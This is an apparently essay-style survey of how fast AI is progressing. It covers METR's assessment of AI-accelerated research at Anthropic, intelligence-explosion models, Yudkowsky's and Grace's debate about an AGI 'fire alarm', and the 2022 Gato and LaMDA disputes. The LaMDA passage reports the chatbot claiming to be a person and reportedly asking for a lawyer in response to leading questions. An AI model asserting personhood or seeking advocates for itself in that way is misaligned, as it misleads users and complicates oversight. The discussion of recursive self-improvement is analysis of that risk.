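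The apparent slowdown in the summer of 2026 was smaller than a lull the year before. By 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score, which was then about 2.7 points below the trend line. In mid-November 2025 the record had been 3.7 points below the line, and GPT-5.2 Pro brought it back to the line within a month.

More evidence against a plateau appeared in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest FrontierMath tier in September, and Kinniment and colleagues still described rapid improvement in November. None of this directly tests Ge and colleagues' model, which concerns time horizons, and the longest horizons are now the hardest to measure. Ge and colleagues call their work a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal. Their argument that exponential growth needs a supply of new methods could be right even though their date was too early.

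The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a slowdown for a different reason. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it makes up a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget. The essay predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027.

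### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could also keep the pace rising by doing more of the research itself. In an Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, technical staff typically said the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

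Those figures imply a small effect. If the rate of progress scales as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold productivity gain only doubles that rate, the exponent is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt thought the same gain would make it about 1.75 times as fast, so people who accept the survey can still disagree considerably about its implications.

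The survey is weak evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that had also relied on a staff survey, and objected to that survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff credited it with several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea.

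Six months later, METR staff reviewed the company's own records of benchmark scores, computing power and staffing for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

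The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

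Catching up may be part of the explanation here too. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic held the record in February 2024, was 3 points behind in September 2025 and held the record again in June 2026.

| Period | Best Anthropic score, points a year | Best score from any company, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.0 |
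| Speed-up | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

These are rough figures from a handful of models, and the second period starts in a lull and ends on a record, which inflates the figures in both columns. But the difference between the columns resembles the one METR found, and a company that is catching up will improve faster than its field for a while. So 1.4 is probably a better guide than 1.9 to how much the field as a whole has sped up.

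METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. At an 80% share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level if the overall pace has doubled, or to about 1.3 times if the true speed-up is 1.4.

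In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says it was still free to share its highest-level conclusions.

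Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and points out that METR saw no clear bottleneck. That reading is possible, but a company can also get a large one-off benefit from AI assistants that doesn't compound.

A more direct test of research ability gave a mixed result. Anthropic reports that outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, work estimated to take an experienced engineer several days to a week, while Opus 4.6 found only two. But Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a lack of time kept it from finding the last insight and completing the task. The task also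 gave quick and clear feedback, which much AI research doesn't. METR's estimate of a doubled pace has a similar limit, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether the loop could sustain itself. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and computing power fixed in his model to test whether progress would keep accelerating. AI can help either by becoming capable of more research tasks or by doing more work per unit of computing on the tasks it already handles.

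The range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes capable of more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power across more tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's estimate of how far one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power.

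Tadepalli estimates a return for both capability and efficiency, meaning the number of times each doubles when total research effort doubles. This return plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns are above 1. He estimates the return at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that account for this uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time.

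The model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not the computing power needed to run experiments or train the next model. Anthropic gave experiments as the reason productivity gains don't translate fully into progress. The 49% could therefore be too high even if the estimates of both returns are right.

The most useful number to estimate better is how fast AI becomes more efficient. Existing estimates differ by about a factor of ten. When simulations are ranked by how fast efficiency improves, an explosion happens in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

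## The smoke-filled room experiment and the missing fire alarm

Better measurements might help specialists notice sooner that AI progress has changed pace, but measurements alone wouldn't get anyone to act. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will arrive without a fire alarm, and he starts from a psychology experiment in which students watched a room fill with smoke and kept doing their paperwork.

### The experiment

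In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and others sat in groups of three with no actors.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% |
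| Three students | 38% (three groups out of eight) |

The groups of three are the most informative because nobody in them had been told to look calm. A student sitting with two calm strangers has some reason to think they know something. If each student in these groups had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, of the groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight, which is far too few to be a chance departure from 98%, even in such a small sample. Only one of the 24 students reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

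Latané and Darley thought that each student looked to the others for a clue, saw people who seemed relaxed, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Grace (2021), in a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes what the students said afterwards. Those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

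Yudkowsky puts more weight on embarrassment. In his version, the students suspect a fire but hide their worry to avoid looking frightened. The interviews seem to favour the original explanation, but they don't rule out Yudkowsky's, because someone who had hidden their fear might well deny it later, even to themselves.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) points to another cause. In this experiment, people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. The listeners couldn't see one another, so nobody's calm face could have misled them, and they had little reason to fear looking foolish. Darley and Latané concluded that each person felt less responsible when others might help.

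Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, lists both pluralistic ignorance and this spreading of responsibility as causes, but his fire alarm essay relies only on pluralistic ignorance. The omission matters because a signal that makes it acceptable to act may do little for people who assume somebody else is dealing with the problem.

### What later studies of bystanders found

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and confirmed that individuals help less when others are present, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If helpfulness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen lone bystander would be more helpful than a randomly chosen accompanied one about 60% of the time. This effect is much smaller than the one in the smoke-filled room experiment.

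The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and says the effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera recordings of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened, so most did nothing. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that the victim got help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

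These results offer only limited reassurance about AI. A street fight is unmistakable, while the students in the smoke experiment had to decide whether anything was wrong. Philpot and colleagues also counted small acts, such as a calming gesture, as intervention. A single bystander can pull an attacker away, but a worried researcher can't pass a law or make rival companies slow down alone. Still, the camera evidence suggests that someone will usually speak up about an obvious danger.

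It is still unclear how much of the bystander effect comes from embarrassment. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* found that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present. This fits the idea that the presence of others inhibits sober people, though alcohol has many other effects.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting no alarm

Yudkowsky's essay addresses people who think AGI is too far away for useful safety work now and propose to start later. He says this plan depends on some future event after which everyone will know it is time to start, and that nobody has convincingly described such an event. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it today, and anyone who preferred to wait ought to have a schedule of what to do and when.

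He argues that if people ignored smoke only because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even longer when an alarm rings, since most alarms are false. But they leave readily, so he concludes that fear of looking foolish must have held them back when they saw smoke. One reader of the essay had a simpler explanation, that schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. On that view, people could train themselves to respond to a chosen AI milestone, regardless of what the milestone proved.

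Much of the essay is about why experts won't see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. But these are only two anecdotes, chosen because they are striking. Fermi's estimate also left a 10% chance that he was wrong, which was enough to justify some preparation.

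Even a perfect forecaster can be surprised in this way. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need another 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on a single missing idea with a 5% chance of being found each year, the best forecast will stay at twenty years until the idea is found. If AGI instead depends on a measurable ability reaching a known level, as beating chess grandmasters did, the forecast will get shorter as the ability improves. The steady trends in the ECI and time horizons suggest that at least part of the path to AGI can be forecast, though nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

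Yudkowsky adds that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most researchers judge difficulty by what they know themselves. A few months before his chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, but physicists outside the project could still have thought it was decades away while his pile was running. Outsiders can likewise underestimate AI progress when companies keep their strongest models private, as OpenAI did with the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

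Researchers also tend to judge the future by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But work at the frontier never feels easy, because companies pay people there to do whatever is still hard, so researchers can't tell from the difficulty of their work whether AGI is close.

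He doubts that confident long-range forecasts come from any real model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. The best programs scored 50% to 60% at the time, and within months one had reached about 70%.

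Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find the two-year question easy. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can have good reason to believe many steps remain without knowing which one comes next. But the silence suggests that the panel hadn't thought about the question in much detail.

His other evidence is a survey of 352 researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. For those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the figure was 44 years. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, because the researchers asked about occupations had just given dates for several particular jobs and may have felt that "all of them" had to come later. Still, a forecast that can change by 77 years for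 such reasons isn't worth much.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and tasks that turned out to be easy

Yudkowsky also argues that no single achievement is likely to convince everyone, because nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires. When researchers attempt many tasks that look hard, they tend to succeed first at those whose difficulty people had overestimated most.

Suppose experts believe that each of ten tasks requires 100 units of general ability, but the tasks really require 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. AI will first succeed at a task when it has only 10 units. Anyone who then concludes that AI has reached 100 units will overestimate its ability tenfold, and sceptics will be right to say that the task was easier than it looked.

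Yudkowsky thinks this happened with chess. Some people had expected a world-champion program to require progress towards AGI. But IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else, so people learned much more about chess than about progress in AI.

He interpreted AlphaGo differently. Its methods looked fairly general, as if its developers had simply applied them to Go, and he concluded that existing techniques would go further towards generality than he had expected. He also decided that the human brain was less impressive at learning than he had thought, since its abilities ought to have been hard to match at Go. But anyone could still answer that Go had turned out to be easy. Nobody has watched a thousand other civilisations develop AI, so nobody can say how soon AGI usually follows a computer's win at Go. The essay's readers also disagreed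 about AlphaGo. One had long expected AI to master Go shortly before the end and was much more worried afterwards, while another had never heard anyone describe Go that way.

The selection argument gets weaker as successes accumulate. By the eighth success in the example above, AI has 80 units of ability, and the reply that the task must have been easy is mostly wrong, though it sounds as reasonable as it did the first time. It is hard to explain the dozens of well-known mathematical problems that AI helped to resolve in 2026 by saying that people had misjudged how hard one or two of them were.

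### How he expected the last years to look

Yudkowsky concludes that there will be no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI". There may be smoke, but people will always be able to argue about it. He infers from leading researchers' articles that they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when an AI impresses them in conversation. He expects this to happen only when AGI has more or less arrived. Conversation seems to have been a poor sign to choose, since ChatGPT struck many people as intelligent but did not settle whether AGI was near.

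He also sketched how the last years might go. Many papers would show AI solving basic problems of thinking at an increasing rate. Cautious researchers would begin to say that AGI was perhaps 15 years away, and later 10. Others would object that AI still couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. Heads of research groups would dismiss talk of extinction as a distraction from issues such as biased loan decisions. If the public panicked, it would be over something trivial, perhaps because of a film.

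Yudkowsky called this story too specific to be likely. He gave substantial weight to a simpler one in which outsiders see very little before the end, as with the Manhattan Project.

AI has since done what the imagined sceptics said it couldn't. It holds sensible conversations, and it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. People still disagree about whether AGI is near, already here or too vague to discuss, much as he predicted. His simpler story has proved less accurate, because much of the progress has happened in public. The incidents and resignations that drew attention in 2026 were also more relevant to the danger than a film would have been.

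He thinks even a clear sign might not help much. He proposes a "law of continued failure", which says that an institution that has badly mishandled a problem will probably mishandle the next warning too. In his example, a country careless enough to use nine-digit numbers as passwords for everyone's bank accounts won't fix the system after a hundred million of the numbers leak. He saw a similar pattern among donors to his research institute. People who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" a year later.

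Yudkowsky suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine a world where everyone gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right response. If acting would feel quite different in that world, uncertainty about the date wasn't what had been stopping them. He advises anyone who plans to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can think of now, and to publish it.

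### Grace's objection that people ignore real alarms

Grace, whose work on technological jumps is discussed above, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She tentatively accepts that fear of being judged makes people less cautious around other people. But she doubts that fire alarms solve that problem, or that people are waiting for one.

Grace's first evidence is that people often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm sounded and the participants sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. A fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is.

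This evidence casts doubt on Yudkowsky's inference, which assumes that people who hesitate over smoke will readily leave when an alarm rings, but it isn't strong. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, and the film doesn't show how three genuine participants would respond to an alarm. Some people who ignore alarms may also be used to drills.

Grace also argues that an alarm can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable if people know that others sometimes stay put and scoff. Common knowledge requires everyone to be sure how everyone else understands the signal. She says she would feel silly standing outside her own house because of an alarm when there was no smoke, and wouldn't expect her housemates to join her.

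Grace thinks alarms also work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and provide evidence that doesn't depend on one person's sense of smell. In a school or dormitory, an authority has already decided that everyone must leave, so leaving shows obedience rather than fear. Most of these effects come in degrees, and AI could have partial versions of them without any one decisive moment. One example she gives of evidence people can cite is a survey she helped run, in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at about 5%. A reader pointed out that giving a risk a 5% probability isn't the same as treating it as serious.

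### Other dangers that had no alarm

Few dangers seem to have had a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. Grace's examples come partly from memory and a quick look at Wikipedia, and she says she knows too little about some of them.

| Danger | Nearest thing to an alarm | How concern developed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Many candidates, including California's wildfires and Greta Thunberg's speeches | Concern became expected on the political left but not everywhere |
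| Ozone depletion | A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences | A few people investigated first, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed the report |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | None that she knows of | A few scientists raised concerns, which led to the Asilomar conference, and others opposed them to the end |
| Covid | None that she knows of | Concern rose and fell in waves, and people judged one another for too much caution and too little |
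| Nuclear weapons | The bombing of Hiroshima | Everyone could see the danger, but it wasn't clear what the equivalent of leaving the building was |

Her point about Hiroshima applies to any alarm. Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. People who agree that a danger is real may still disagree about what to do. In a burning building the response is obvious, but with AI, people could reasonably favour anything from more research to a complete ban.

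A critic of Grace's essay agreed that alarms are rare but thought this supported Yudkowsky. He cited Covid, climate change, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as failures to act in time. His objection has some force. Grace's cases show that concern can grow without an alarm and, in the ozone case, lead to action, but they don't show that this usually happens soon enough. Grace herself says the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI.

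### How concern spreads from one person to the next

In Grace's account, groups usually deal with ambiguous danger by testing one another's reactions. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. If another person takes the question seriously, the first can sound a little more worried, and eventually someone goes to look. The process can also work in reverse. Grace and some colleagues once heard an extremely loud bang in a city square. They remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and secretly looked it up on her phone.

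The first person to act takes the greatest social risk and makes acting easier for the next. Suppose ten people will each leave a smoky room once enough others have left. The first will leave alone, the second needs one person to have left, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. All ten will leave, one after another, without an alarm. But if the second person needs two others to have left instead of one, only the first will leave. One brave person can therefore matter a great deal, and two groups with almost the same worries can behave in opposite ways.

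Once enough people have left, they may form a camp whose members approve of one another's concern and stop caring what the other side thinks, as happened with climate change. They then no longer fear embarrassment for showing concern, and some may feel embarrassed to show too little. Grace thinks this probably makes it easier for many people to join but harder for everyone to agree in the end.

She isn't convinced that fear is the main issue either. She expects it would feel just as awkward to leave the room because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, which nobody would mistake for cowardice. People may dislike standing out in any way, or may feel that leaving is a bid to lead the group. To distinguish these explanations, she suggests saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out, which should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier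 if they are worried about seeming to give orders. She guesses it would make leaving easier.

Grace questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment made a mistake. There was no fire, so the students who stayed were right. Perhaps people are too jumpy when alone, and being with others corrects this. Experiments can't easily settle the question, because researchers can't put people in real danger. She guesses that social pressure works against caution somewhat more often than for it.

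### What Grace would do about it

Grace offers 16 remedies, many based on how real alarms work. Several make it easier to speak up. People who are already worried can say so in public, so others don't have to be first, and everybody can respond to an odd-sounding concern with curiosity instead of laughter. Small groups help because people admit a worry more easily to one person than to a full auditorium, so the organiser of a meeting could have people talk in pairs before anyone addresses the room. Giving people another reason to act cautiously also helps. If the drinks are outside, a guest can leave a crowded party without appearing to fear infection.

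Other remedies rely on rules written in advance. A dean who requires students to leave the building whenever the alarm rings doesn't look frightened, because there is no fire when the dean writes the rule. Grace suggests that an AI company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who would have the authority to tell people to set a project aside. Individuals can also name in advance the event that would change their behaviour, so they will at least notice if they start making excuses.

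She also suggests building an alarm for AI, as engineers did for fire. Somebody could choose measurable benchmarks, get respected authorities to agree on what each result would require, and publicise how close AI had come. Yudkowsky would object that people will dispute the results. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research are some evidence that people can still argue over a threshold set in advance. But whether AI has passed a particular threshold is a narrower question than whether to worry at all, and someone with authority can settle it.

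### Where they agree and what would tell them apart

Yudkowsky and Grace both think that the presence of others can stop people from acting on an ambiguous danger. Both advise people to ask how much of their calm comes from those around them, and neither recommends waiting until all doubt disappears.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what someone should do while still unsure. Yudkowsky says to act now, because the uncertainty will feel much the same until the end. Grace thinks that is a bad reason to act. She expects the evidence and the public conversation to keep changing, so she thinks people should keep judging them and correct for the bias towards calm.

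If Yudkowsky is right, people will explain away one milestone after another, and AI will pass thresholds set in advance without anyone doing what they had promised. Grace's account implies instead that concern should rise in steps, as new evidence appears or respected people speak out, with each step making the next easier. Public concern had grown by 2026, which supports Grace's view that opinion can move before AGI. But people still disagree about what counts as AGI, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt that any sign will be undeniable. These observations don't show whether people will act in time.

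A better test would compare what AI researchers say privately with what they say in front of colleagues. If they are much more worried in private, social pressure is probably hiding their concern. Whoever runs the survey could then publish the private answers and see whether people's behaviour changes. A large change would support Yudkowsky's view that common knowledge matters, though it would also show that an ordinary survey can create some common knowledge. If publication didn't change behaviour but stronger evidence of danger did, the main obstacle would be doubt about the danger.

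Grace's approach also depends on the people who speak first making it easier for others to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares have since described the opposite possibility, which they call the Lemoine effect, in which someone raises a concern too early, others rightly dismiss it, and it becomes harder to raise again. If early speakers are usually wrong in ways that people remember, speaking early could slow the spread of concern.

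## Gato and LaMDA, the contested claims of 2022

In 2022, people prematurely announced two AI milestones. In May, some readers took Gato, a DeepMind program, for a first, weak form of AGI, and researchers argued about it for weeks. In June, a Google engineer said that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Almost all researchers rejected that claim.

### How one network handled text, games and a robot arm

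Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, applied the next-token prediction of language models to images, video games and robots by turning all the data into a single sequence of tokens. They split text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and represented each button press as a whole number. They scaled continuous quantities, such as the turning force on a robot's joint, to between −1 and 1, then sorted them into 1,024 equal bins numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. A value of 0.25 is five-eighths of the way along that range, so it becomes token 32,640. They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network converted each square into numbers for the main network.

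Gato then learned to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ *m*ₗ log *p*(token *l*, given all earlier tokens)

Here *m*ₗ is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learned to predict text and actions, but not what it would see next.

The researchers usually set Gato a task by giving it part of a successful demonstration, followed by the current screen or camera image. The network produced an action one token at a time, and software turned the tokens into a button press or a movement. Gato used the same 1.2 billion parameters for all of this. GPT-3 had almost 150 times as many, but DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay.

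### What the 604 tasks measured

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks: 596 control tasks, such as games and robot movements, and eight collections of text and images. In its best-known result, Gato achieved more than half the expert score on over 450 of the 604 tasks.

The "expert" for each control task was usually another program, a specialised AI agent whose recorded behaviour Gato learned to imitate. The researchers counted the specialist's best sustained performance as 100% and random actions as 0%. If random play earns 10 points in a game and the specialist earns 110, Gato scores 50% by earning 60. The researchers scored only simulated control tasks this way, so the text and image collections couldn't have counted towards the 450.

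Half of an expert's score could also be well below human level. In seven of 51 Atari games, the expert itself scored below the average person. Gato matched or beat the average person in 23 of the games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person in 44. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* notes that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of the time.

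The figure of 604 also depends on what counts as a separate task. A single simulated 3D world supplied 254 of the tasks, and counting it as one task would reduce the total to 351. A developer can add hundreds of tasks in one release by recording more specialists, so a jump in the count needn't mean a system has become better at learning.

### Little sign of transfer

If Gato was general in a deeper sense, learning some tasks should have helped it learn others. Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then gave a smaller, 364-million-parameter version of Gato some demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had been trained on less data beforehand, or none.

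| New task | Effect of earlier training on everything | Effect of earlier training on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole attached to a cart | Better than training on related tasks alone | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Slightly better than training on related tasks alone | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in the 3D world | No better than training on related tasks alone | Helpful |
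| Atari boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

Gato did better with the robot arm. In its original data, robots had stacked only red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new demonstrations. But this task was very similar to one Gato had already learned.

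Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, concluded in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022) that earlier training helps when the new task is closely related, does little when it isn't, and can hinder learning. He thought Gato was no more general than the collection of specialists it had copied, though fitting them all into one network might be useful. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers who work on robots and simulated agents, also found that Gato did not fully benefit from its shared design. The results on four tasks offer little evidence of broader transfer, but four tasks are too few to rule it out, especially in such a small network.

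### A milestone or nothing much

On 13 May 2022, an opinion piece in The Next Web (2022) compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher and one of Gato's creators, replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints the rest of his thread, in which he listed work still to do, including bigger and safer models, better memory and more kinds of data. He said that solving these problems would deliver AGI. He was making the strong claim that researchers already had the main idea, but he didn't say that Gato was AGI.

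In *"A Generalist Agent": New DeepMind Publication*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, though not yet superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

Another reader objected that Gato "just" does mimicry and couldn't imagine the results of several possible actions and choose among them. When someone suggested that critics were moving the goalposts, he replied that he had considered planning necessary since before he heard of Gato. Gato's training gives his objection some support, because the model never learned to predict what it would see next. Others answered that a network can learn some planning by imitating agents that plan, and one proposed the term "proto-AGI" as a compromise.

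In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus argued that models like Gato combined moments of brilliance with complete failures of understanding, and that making them bigger hadn't fixed this. He quoted Murray Shanahan, also of DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scale alone would produce human-level generalisation.

Sourbut was unimpressed for a different reason. He expected major advances in AI agents within the next two decades, but nothing in the paper surprised him because it combined techniques that researchers had used for years. People could therefore dismiss Gato either because they thought AGI was far away or because Gato was the progress they expected towards it.

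These people had all seen the same scores. They disagreed because each applied a different standard.

| Standard for "general" | Who used it | Verdict on Gato |
|---|---|---|
| One system does many different tasks, at any level of skill | Kokotajlo, by implication | AGI below human level |
| A system can learn new things without prior training | The Next Web | Not AGI |
| A system is as capable, resourceful and wide-ranging as a human | Marcus | Not AGI |
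| A system can plan by simulating what its actions would do | A reader on LessWrong | Not AGI |

"Sub-human-level AGI" is a contradiction under Marcus's standard but makes sense under Kokotajlo's. Nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand, so Gato's results could not show that either was wrong. Loukides (2022) recalls in *Closer to AGI?* that the usual complaint had once been that AI systems were good at only one thing. That complaint did not apply to Gato, but its critics had others. People were still arguing over the term in September 2026, when they disagreed about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

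Sourbut wanted DeepMind to hold back more than four tasks, including some truly unlike the training data, and said that success on those would change his view substantially. A test like this is more useful than a verdict on whether Gato is AGI, because it can also be applied to later systems.

In February 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of such tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) had taken a somewhat different route, starting with a language model that could already process images and training it to control robots, play games and operate software. The resulting agent beat or nearly matched many specialists. De Freitas was right that a single network could go much further than Gato. But Gato was weak evidence of this, because much of the later agent's breadth came from what its language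 model had already learned.

### What Lemoine claimed about LaMDA

Some researchers worried that talk of AGI was doing the whole field a disservice, according to MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022). A few weeks later, on 11 June, a much stranger claim reached a much larger audience when the Washington Post published Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). The article was about Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI team and had spent months testing LaMDA.

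Lemoine said that LaMDA thought and felt like a human child, as Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*. His internal report was more careful about LaMDA's sentience: "We can't answer that question definitively at this point" (quoted in Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*).

Lemoine's main public evidence was a transcript he published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). He said that he and a colleague had combined several conversations and edited some of their own questions, but none of LaMDA's answers. The way they asked the questions is a bigger problem than the editing. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA answered that it wanted everyone to understand "that I am, in fact, a person". A program trained on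 human dialogue will often give the answer a question suggests. To learn anything from the answer, Lemoine would at least have had to suggest the opposite to LaMDA and see whether it agreed with that too.

Google put Lemoine on leave in early June. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google accused him of breaching confidentiality by hiring a lawyer for LaMDA and talking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine disputed hiring the lawyer, saying LaMDA had asked for one and he had only made the introduction. Google fired him on 22 July. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

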